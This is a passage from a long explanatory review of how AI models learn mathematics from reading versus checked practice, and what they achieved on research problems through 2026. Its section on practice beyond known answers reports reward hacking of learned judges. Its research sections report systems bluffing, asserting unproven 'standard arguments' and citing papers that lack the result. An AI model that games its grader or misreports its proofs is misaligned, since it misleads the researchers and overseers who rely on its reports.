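A gain of 2.1 points is small, but the models started from scores of only 5% to 9%, and all three improved by roughly two points. Individual results varied by one to three points between runs, so the average is more reliable than any single score. The mixture test is more persuasive. When Son and colleagues replaced half of a large DASD set with ResearchMath attempts and kept the total number of tokens the same, all three models improved on every type of test. The largest gain was 5.7 points, on writing proofs, as judged by another AI model.

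Son and colleagues suggest that wrong answers can help because even a failed attempt exposes the student to concepts and lines of reasoning that rarely occur in competition solutions. They measured the variety of each training set by comparing numerical summaries of the reasoning, and found that ResearchMath was the most varied. They can't rule out other causes, since the three sets also came from different teachers. A failed attempt may also contain many correct steps, in which case the student is learning from correct mathematics mixed with some errors.

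The result gives some support to the idea of an archive of failed attempts. It also weakens the objection that models can't learn from failures because there are too many ways to be wrong, at least when the failures are serious attempts at real problems. It is not evidence about learning from a bounded corpus, because the students and their teachers had all learned from large amounts of outside text. A system trained only on the literature would have to write its own attempts, and unless it was already fairly good, these might be much worse than the ones Son and colleagues used.

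### Starting with almost no human mathematics

A few systems start with hardly any human mathematics. The best known is AlphaGeometry, an olympiad geometry program that solved 25 out of 30 olympiad problems. Its language model learned only from about 100 million computer-generated proofs. But people wrote its rules of deduction, chose the types of points and lines it could construct, and translated the problems into its notation, so it did not have to discover useful concepts such as circles, midpoints or equal angles.

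Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues described in 2024, started with only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory, in a formal language. A network with random starting values proposed statements, tried to prove them, and trained on the results. It aimed for statements that were hard for it but still provable, so the difficulty rose as it improved. This comes close to learning mathematics without any text, but mathematicians had taken a very long time to arrive at those axioms, and the theorems Minimo proved were elementary.

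In Absolute Zero (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model invents small programming puzzles, solves them, and learns from whether its answers are right, which a computer checks by running the code. The model got better at mathematics this way without any problems written by people. The "zero" refers only to this stage, because the model was a Qwen model already pretrained on an enormous amount of human text, including a great deal of mathematics and code.

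All three systems show that a machine can generate its own practice, but not that it can do without human ideas. A commenter known as Kaarel proposed a test that would show this, in a discussion under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a post by the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The system would have to solve more than 95% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems without ever having seen any human text, including proofs, problems and libraries of theorems. It would get the problems in the bare language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Kaarel would allow the system to generate its own training problems, as AlphaGeometry's developers did, provided that the generator revealed very little human mathematics.

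The test is far harder than it may sound because it starts from set theory. Every object in ZFC is a set, so even numbers have to be defined as sets. The number 2, for example, is usually defined as the set whose two members are the empty set and the set containing only the empty set. Fractions, functions and polynomials all need further definitions. Without names for these concepts, even a short olympiad problem would become an enormous formula about sets, and a system that worked on the formula directly would have almost no chance of solving it. The system would first have to identify recurring patterns and name the useful ones.

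Benson-Tilsen thought it would be "really crazy to see" a system pass Kaarel's test, because the system would have to invent so many concepts. Benson-Tilsen expected AI to do very impressive things with algebraic work, meaning work where the right concepts already exist and the remaining task is to combine and manipulate them. The hard part is inventing many new concepts to make sense of the material, then treating those concepts as the new material and inventing more on top of them. Human mathematics went through this cycle many times, and a system that passed the test would have to go through much of it alone.

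Benson-Tilsen would be much less sure what to conclude if the system solved only a quarter of the problems, because some may need surprisingly few new concepts. Kaarel suggested Cantor's theorem as a smaller target. It states that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. The proof is short. If each member is paired with a subset, the members that don't belong to the subset they are paired with form a subset that the pairing has missed. Kaarel thought it would be startling if such a system found even this, but Benson-Tilsen was less confident.

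Kaarel guessed that a fair number of people who expected human-level AI within two or three years would have thought the full test passable in 2025. The models that solved open problems in 2026 don't show whether a model could pass it, because they had all learned from human mathematics and already had its concepts. Their results fit Benson-Tilsen's prediction about algebraic work, but Benson-Tilsen admits that it is hard to say in advance how much of a given problem is algebraic. After AI solves a problem, a sceptic can always conclude that the problem needed few new ideas.

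The argument is encouraging for most research by a system that learns from the literature. A corpus of textbooks and papers contains the concepts that took mathematicians centuries to find, and their definitions take up only a tiny part of the text. If Benson-Tilsen is right, these concepts would be the hardest part of the corpus to replace with practice. The system would still have difficulty at the highest level of research, where it must build a new theory and the concept it needs is not yet in any book.

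### Models that stop at a past date

One way to test whether a model can invent concepts is to train it only on text from before a certain date and see whether it arrives at later ideas. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. For mathematics, a natural target is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which introduced an abstract machine that can carry out any calculation a modern computer can.

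Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, mention both examples as reasons for building such models. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and compute on recent web pages. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language and handling numbers. It did worse on general knowledge, but about half of that gap disappeared when they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930.

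Talkie's developers do not report asking it to prove later theorems. Their closest test was computer programming, which is a formal skill like mathematics but didn't exist in 1930. They gave their models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and then asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each. Models trained on old text did far worse than modern ones, and their only correct answers were single lines, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to one of the examples.

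The best answer was to a question about a simple cipher. The prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for one that decodes it. The model copied the encoding program and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood what an inverse is, which is plausible, but inventing the idea of a computer would require much more. Results improved slowly as the models got larger, unlike LittleLearner's grade 8 results.

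These tests depend on keeping later text out of the training data, which is difficult. A book from 1920 may have a modern introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. Despite a filter, talkie can still state that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933 and give some information about the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 historical events. It measures how unexpected each event is to a model whose training text ends before or after the event. The check isn't perfect, because even a correct answer about an earlier event can come from a leaked modern account. Leaks would be a worse problem for mathematics, because a single page of a later textbook could reveal the concept that the model was supposed to invent.

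Tuning raises the same difficulty. Levine and colleagues tuned talkie by having Anthropic's Claude judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version of talkie picked up a modern habit of writing in lists. The untuned version would be better for testing mathematics.

Levine and colleagues also measured how scanning errors affect learning, which matters for training on the older mathematical literature. For the same compute, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human-typed copies. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. More recent software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Both percentages are for ordinary prose, and the loss may be greater for pages full of formulas.

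## What practice adds to reading

Checked practice helped the restricted models only modestly with harder material. LittleLearner improved mainly on primary-school questions, and Limite's score on research questions was the same at the end as after the first round. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gained far more, and its score on a school competition rose from 16% to 78%. How much a model gains depends heavily on what it could already do, because of the arithmetic of the method.

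### How scores change the model

*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a competition problem as an example: find the largest whole number *n* for which *n*³ + 100 is divisible by *n* + 10. One way to solve it is to notice that *n*³ + 1000 is always a multiple of *n* + 10. If *n*³ + 100 is also a multiple, *n* + 10 must divide the difference, 900. The largest possible value of *n* + 10 is therefore 900, so *n* is 890.

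Suppose a model writes eight attempts at this problem and two of them end in 890. The checker gives those two a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0, so the mean score is 0.25. The training program subtracts this mean from each score:

correct attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

wrong attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

These differences are the weights for the next parameter update. The program makes every token of the two correct attempts more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and every token of the six wrong ones less probable, with a weight of 0.25. The model is then slightly more likely to start a similar problem the way the correct attempts did.

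The method is crude because it gives every token in an attempt the same weight. It reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the observation about 900. If an attempt includes that observation but gets the final subtraction wrong, the method penalizes every step, including the observation. Over many problems, these errors in assigning credit tend to cancel out, since useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

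Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, also divide each weight by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how much they vary. This gives a rare success more influence:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Weight of each correct attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt | The same weights after division |
|---|---|---|---|
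| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This matters little for problems the model always solves, but it has the most to learn from problems it never solves.

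Earlier training therefore has to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Guo and colleagues used groups of 16 attempts. At that size, a model that succeeds one time in ten will produce at least one success in 81% of groups. At one in a thousand the figure is 1.6%, and at one in a million only about one group in 60,000 contains a success to learn from.

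AlphaZero could start from random play because even a game between two players moving at random often has a winner. A network with random parameters that tries to write a proof produces only gibberish. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that this is why practice for language models always begins with a pretrained model.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

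To make R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues took DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with general pretraining, and had it practice on problems without first showing it any worked solutions. They prompted it only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own markers. A program rewarded correct final answers and adherence to this format.

R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, an earlier year of the competition Limite's developers used, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The attempts became much longer, although the scoring did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step.

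Guo and colleagues trained their model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or 5.3 million attempts in all. They report going through the question set 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions, including some on programming and logic. If the questions averaged 100 tokens, which is a guess, they came to 21 million tokens, about as much as a student reads on the way to a doctorate in mathematics. The model's attempts contained far more text, about 27 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 each, which is over a quarter of the estimated size of the published literature. The checker added very little information, because a pass or fail on each answer is at most one bit, and 5.3 million bits fit in 0.7 megabytes, roughly the size of a novel's text.

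Human examples of reasoning were unnecessary for this kind of problem, and a small number of them hurt performance. R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so Guo and colleagues also made a more readable model, R1. After they first trained it on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, it scored only 59.0% on AIME. More practice brought it to 74.0%, and the finished model scored 79.8%.

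It is less clear how much of R1-Zero's ability came from practice and how much it had beforehand. As with Limite, part of the improvement probably came from learning to use long answers. The score jumped when Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length late in training. They conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation. The R1-Zero results don't show whether a model trained on much less text would have had the same potential.

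### Practice beyond known answers

R1-Zero's checker compared each answer with a known one, so somebody had already solved every mathematical problem it trained on. Hilton argues in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that this kind of training limits how capable a system can become. To surpass human ability, a system must practise on problems that people can't solve, and its trainers need a way to recognize correct solutions that no person could have produced. A fixed collection of human work doesn't give them a way to do that.

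Hilton thinks that two additions would be sufficient, given enough scale. One is automatic problem generation. The problems would have to cover most of the mathematics that people care about and increase in difficulty in small steps, so that some are always just within reach. The other is reliable translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language such as Lean. Hilton doubts that a checker of ordinary prose could stay accurate as the system improves, or that purely formal problems could capture what mathematicians find interesting.

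Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that translation may not be needed. Greenblatt guessed that the gold-medal results of 2025 came from models that had learned to check ordinary written proofs, with little help from formal ones. Mathematicians have mostly got better at proving things by checking each other's written proofs, and Greenblatt saw no strong reason why models couldn't do the same. A good checker would also let a model search through enormous numbers of informal proofs while working on a problem.

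Hilton agreed about the 2025 results but suspected that the training still relied on numerical answers or reference solutions, which are unavailable beyond the human level. Human mathematicians show that informal checking can work in principle. However, Hilton considers machine-learning systems less robust than people by default, and AI is already more proficient with formal proof languages than most mathematicians. Formal checking therefore seemed the more natural route to Hilton, who was not confident about this.

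DeepSeek's experience gives Hilton some support. Guo and colleagues did not use learned judges for mathematics because they had found that, in large-scale practice, a model learns to get high scores from the judge without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Even for general conversation, they used judges of human preference only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. Better judges would be harder to fool, but they would also have to remain reliable through more practice by stronger models.

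A model trained on a fixed dataset might still surpass every individual author before it reached Hilton's ceiling. If the dataset held the whole literature, the model might be able to combine methods from fields that hardly any living mathematician knows together, and prove theorems that no specialist would. Nobody knows how much new mathematics could come from such combinations.

### AlphaProof

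Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is close to Hilton's plan, although it works on competition problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter network that proposes the next step of a Lean proof and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the proposals, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the search continues from the most promising positions.

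The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics, roughly 50 times over. It then learned from 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a position in a proof with the next step a person took. These steps totaled only about 5 million tokens.

Practice required far more Lean problems than people had written. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean, with several translations of each, producing around 80 million formal statements. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, the model's first translation was correct 60% of the time. A mistranslated problem was usually still useful for practice, because it was a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. Translations used for practice can therefore be less reliable than Hilton's plan seems to require. Accuracy matters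 more when someone wants the answer to a particular question, so human experts translated the problems when AlphaProof attempted a real olympiad.

Another program chose AlphaProof's practice problems. It favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and gave low priority to those that AlphaProof always proved or always failed. It also allowed more search on problems that AlphaProof had recently failed. Unlike R1-Zero, AlphaProof learned only from its successes. A tenth of its training material still came from Mathlib.

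This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. The translation took another 100,000. The finished system's success rate depended on how much computation it could spend on each new problem:

| Computation per problem | Past International Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam undergraduate competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
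| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

For the last two rows, Gemini and a simpler program wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as easier cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof trained on these together with the original. Litt's students do something similar by hand when they work through examples and special cases. At the 2024 International Olympiad, AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each problem took it two to three days, far longer than contestants get.

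With the most computation, AlphaProof solved 76% of past olympiad problems in number theory but only 20% in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues point out that these competitions use a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research keeps adding new ones. They measured the effect of practice and search, so their results don't establish how much of the 300 billion tokens AlphaProof needed to read first.

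### New abilities or better odds

A model might do better after practice because it has learned a new method, or because it more consistently uses a method it already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish the two by allowing many attempts at each problem. If practice teaches new methods, the practised model should solve some problems that the original can't solve however many tries it gets.

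Several open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, did better on single attempts after checked practice, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points. But when the models had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original versions matched the practised ones and then solved more. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its practised version did. In another experiment, practice raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell. Practice seems to have made the model stop using some approaches that had worked only occasionally.

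Lucky guesses could explain some of this result, but not all of it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working on the hardest problems each model had solved. On school word problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the practised model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, though this is a tiny sample.

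By contrast, distilling a Qwen model by training it on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved its results at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can supply new ways of reasoning and that current methods of practice don't. This fits Limite's history, in which the largest gain came from a teacher.

Yue and colleagues' practised models had mostly trained on school problems, and they left open whether much more practice would eventually let such models overtake the original. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA reported that longer practice on more varied tasks let a small model solve some problems that its starting version failed however many tries it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues. Other studies that Shen and colleagues cite found that practice combines existing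 skills into new ones, or that it leads to sudden breakthroughs on some problems and none on others.

Shen and colleagues examined the question in chess, where researchers can calculate how likely a model is to choose each legal move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally had them practice on puzzles. Each puzzle has one best move at every turn, and the model scored a point only if it found them all.

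On easy puzzles, practice mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move that had a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices. But it also strengthened some wrong moves the model already favoured. Single-attempt accuracy therefore improved steadily, while the larger models' success within 16 attempts hardly changed.

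A move that the original model makes 5% of the time is not new in Yue's sense, since the model has a better than even chance of making it at least once in 16 tries. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the original model will solve it about once in 8,000 attempts. If practice raises the probability of each move to 50%, the model will solve it once in eight. A research proof can take dozens of steps, so better odds at each step can let a model finish a proof it otherwise never would. The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one therefore matters less for research than the dispute suggests.

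AlphaProof provides some direct evidence that long practice can extend what a system can solve. Its final version proved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, a rate earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. Yue and colleagues found the reverse for language models. AlphaProof had many more problems to practise on than those models did, and it learned only from complete proofs that Lean had accepted, but it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

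In chess, the models considered more and better alternatives after practice, but they did not look further ahead and still had trouble with lines of more than five moves.

### How reading affects later practice

Shen and colleagues also measured how the amount of reading affects what practice can achieve. They fitted this formula to the chess results:

score = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*₀)

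*L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, *N* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of pretraining tokens, and *C* is the compute spent on practice. The first term is the score after a fixed reference amount of practice, *C*₀, and *g* is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in *C*. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after equal practice, and ranking them by loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by score. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during practice, and the amount of pretraining data affected this rate more than model size did.

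A smaller experiment with mathematics showed the same pattern. Shen and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 versions during training, the earliest after 10 billion tokens. The range from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens includes the estimated size of the published literature. They then trained each version on worked solutions and had it practise on 24,900 problems. The versions that had read more scored higher and improved faster.

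This suggests that a shortage of text would lower the starting point and also make practice less productive. However, the versions trained on more text had also used more compute, and repeated passes over a smaller corpus might have given some of the same benefit. The problems were at school level, and the formula applies only to the early part of practice, before scores level off.

The chess results also suggest how to divide compute between reading and practice. When compute is scarce, nearly all of it should go to reading, because practice achieves little with a weak model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for practice rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* offers a mathematical explanation of why the order of training matters, which is that varied, well-balanced pretraining builds hidden abilities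 that later training can activate.

### Putting the working into the text

Published mathematics leaves out most of the working, which a model could get from practice or from text where someone has already filled it in. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model, write out an expert's thoughts about each document in a collection, then added this reasoning trace to the end of the document. In one example, the document simply states that the answer to a divisibility problem is 890. A model trained on this sentence alone can do little more than memorize the number. A similar model wrote a 1,054-token trace that explains the answer.

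Wang and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of mathematical and educational web pages, one with traces and one without. The traces took up so many of those tokens that the model with traces read only about a third as many documents. In a second experiment, they limited the original text to 10 billion tokens and trained each model on 40 billion tokens. One model read the original text four times, while the other read it about once with traces added.

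| Training text | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (school competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens without traces | 19.2% | 9.1% |
| 100 billion tokens with traces | 50.1% | 21.8% |
| 10 billion tokens, read four times | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 billion tokens, read once with traces | 30.5% | 12.9% |

The second experiment is closer to learning from a bounded corpus. In Muennighoff's tests on web pages, four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, but on mathematical problems the traces did much better than repeated passes. However, Qwen3-8B, which generated the traces, had learned from trillions of tokens, so the traces count as outside data and the method is partly distillation.

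It is unclear how capable the model that writes the traces has to be. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues compared traces from two writers by further training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each set. Traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter writer gave better results on six of eight tests than traces from the 7-billion-parameter one. A model trained only on a bounded corpus might therefore write useful traces for itself even if it were fairly weak, though both of these writers had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier method, BoLT, that aims to improve a model's traces over repeated rounds, but researchers had tested it only on a small scale.

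Research papers may also benefit less than textbooks. The traces for expert-level documents were shorter than those for undergraduate ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that expert texts contain more specialized concepts but do not necessarily need more reasoning steps. Alternatively, the writer of the traces may have understood these texts less well and so had less to add.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues combined traces with practice in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026). They had gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, insert thoughts at suitable places in web pages, then trained Llama-3-8B on the result. Llama then practised on other pages. It read the beginning of a passage, wrote its own thoughts and a continuation, and got a point if gpt-oss-120b judged the continuation close enough to the real one. After a final round of ordinary checked practice on about 14,000 mathematical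 questions, its average accuracy on five tests was 38%, compared with 12% after the same final practice without the earlier stages.

Traces may help most when models train on them early. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained on examples of reasoning during pretraining with models trained on them only afterwards. The early examples gave an average gain of 19%, and intensive later training on high-quality examples did not make up the difference. Here too the reasoning came from outside the original text, so none of these experiments shows what a model could achieve with traces it generated itself.

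### Problems and checks from within the corpus

Under the "prediction and practice" reading, practice counts as learning from text alone if the problems and checks come from the corpus or from tools such as Lean. Tan's exercise of continuing a passage suggests one source of problems, because any document can supply both the question and the answer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes a similar method, which rewards a model for predicting the next segment of ordinary text. The method raised Qwen3-8B-Base's results by 4.6% when used as further pretraining, and by 3.4% when ordinary post-training followed.

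*RLP* (Hatamizadeh et al., 2026) rewards a model for thoughts that help it predict what comes next. This raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average score across a set of tests from 42.8% to 61.3%. Both methods began with models trained on a great deal of outside text, but neither depends on a bank of human-written problems.

A model trained to predict what an author wrote may get no credit for finding a different valid proof, and may be rewarded for reproducing the author's mistake. A better exercise would be to hide the proof of a published theorem, have the model look for one, and check the result with Lean. The statements that Alexander and colleagues extracted from papers would supply about nine times as many problems as AlphaProof's translator started with. The model could then generate variants of these problems, much as Absolute Zero generates programming puzzles.

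Translation into Lean would be the main obstacle. AlphaProof's translator began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand, few enough to include in the corpus. But the translator was also a version of Gemini, so it had been trained on Gemini's non-mathematical text as well. A system limited to mathematical writing would have to learn translation from Mathlib and a small set of examples, and nobody is known to have tried this on AlphaProof's scale.

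Current recipes take much more from outside the corpus. Developers use large banks of problems with known answers, some of which they pay experts to write, and Patel considers such data a main reason for recent progress. These problems count as text and would add little to the corpus's length. R1-Zero's questions, for example, would add only about one part in 5,000 to a corpus the size of the published literature. Developers also use stronger models to supply traces, translations and judgements. These models are much harder to replace, because what they supply draws on trillions of tokens that the corpus doesn't contain.

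## What current systems have done in research mathematics

Commercial developers combine all these ingredients and set no limit on outside text, which is the "open supply" reading of "text alone". Their systems first reached gold-medal standard in school competitions, then moved on to research questions with known answers, and then to problems that nobody had solved.

### Research questions with known answers

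FrontierMath is the best-known test at this level. According to *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), its main part consists of unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. Each has a definite answer, such as a whole number, that a program can check. The best models solved about 20% of the problems in April 2025. By September 2026 they solved 94%, as the writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

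A problem with a definite answer is easy to mark, but a model can sometimes find the answer without being able to prove it. It might work out a few small cases and guess the general pattern from them. In the First Proof project, mathematicians pose lemmas from papers they have not yet put online and ask for complete proofs rather than just final answers.

The organizers released the first ten questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for a week. *First Proof* (2026) says that most of the questions were lemmas from larger works whose main results were beyond the systems of the time, and that they test only "the final and most well-specified stage of math research". Anyone could take part, and the organizers neither graded the proofs nor checked how much people had helped the models.

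*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a proper test, using ten problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. The contributors first tried their problems on several public models with a limit of 30 minutes. The organizers dropped two problems because a model had found a result in the literature that quickly gave the answer. The models solved none of the ten that remained.

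Abouzaid and colleagues then ran four stronger systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses from university teams, programs that call public models many times to draft, check and revise a proof. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions much as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written each one.

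For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a proof that needed no more than minor corrections. For two more, the best attempt had an approach that might work after substantial repairs. No system made real progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry. The count of seven combines the results of all four systems, so any one system may have produced such proofs for fewer problems.

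The referees repeatedly noticed that the systems wrote out routine steps in detail and hurried over the hardest ones. In some solutions, the systems said that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. They may have learned this from published proofs, which also skip steps. A proof's author can usually fill in the missing steps, but these systems often couldn't.

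### Open problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia gives an early measure of success on open problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is built on a version of the company's Gemini model. One part writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, another looks for mistakes, and a third revises the solution. The cycle repeats until the checker approves or the attempts run out. The model catches more of its own errors when it checks the solution in a separate step. Feng and colleagues suggest that this may be because training rewards bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

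Aletheia scored 95% on a set of olympiad-level problems. On a private set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct, so it solved about half the set. It often reported that it had failed, which the mathematicians working with it found useful because they had fewer wrong proofs to read.

Aletheia's success rate on open problems was far lower. Feng and colleagues tried it on 700 Paul Erdős problems listed as open in a public database kept by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. It solved four by itself, or 0.6%. Most of the solutions were quite elementary. Feng and colleagues rate the novelty of three as negligible and of the fourth as minor.

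Aletheia's best independent result is a general rule for eigenweights, a family of constants that appear in a formula in arithmetic geometry. Feng and two other mathematicians had calculated some examples but had not found the rule. Aletheia found it without human intervention, using techniques from a different field that the three did not know. A person wrote the final paper, because Feng and colleagues hold that only people can take responsibility for a paper's contents.

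On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an unreleased model produced them, using the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result on average. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

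Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break down the results. Their percentages give these approximate numbers:

| Result | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| Solution of special cases | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 38 | 0.9% |
| Nothing released | 3,628 | 90.7% |

Most of the 372 results were general proofs or disproofs, and 78 were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single exception. A list made up mainly of counterexamples would have been less impressive, because a computer can sometimes find one by trying a great many cases. About 42% of all the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

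One result concerned equations built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, which has the whole-number solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The corresponding question for fractions remained open because nobody could find a suitable way to pick out the whole numbers from the fractions. OpenAI's model settled the question with a 62-page proof that avoids this step.

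A full-solution rate of 5.9% is about ten times Aletheia's rate on the Erdős problems, though the comparison is loose because the problems were different and OpenAI chose its own. The successes were not mainly on obscure questions. They included 90 problems from a "top 500" list of open problems in all of mathematics, though AI systems compiled that list. That is a success rate of at least 18% on the list, twice the rate for the whole set.

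OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, which shows how much the figure depends on the choice of problems. Random sampling would be a better guide. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample from OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures by human mathematicians.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the new results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. It concerns the zeta function, which for values of *s* greater than 1 is the sum

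ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only at points whose real part is ½. The positions of these points determine how regularly the primes are spaced. If none of them has a real part above some number θ, the count of primes below *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x*^θ.

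AI systems have made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude, drawing on decades of earlier research, had raised the known minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros with real part ½ from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company did not expect these techniques to lead to a full proof. A paper in OpenAI's October release then proved that no zero has a real part above ⅞. Nobody had previously proved this for any bound below 1.

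Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November. For numbers up to 10¹⁶, which include about 280 trillion primes, the October result limits the error to roughly 100 trillion, while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 100 million.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. At ten tokens a line, which is a guess, it would be longer than all of Mathlib. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files by computer and found no errors and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A second checking program, written independently by other people, also accepted the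 proof.

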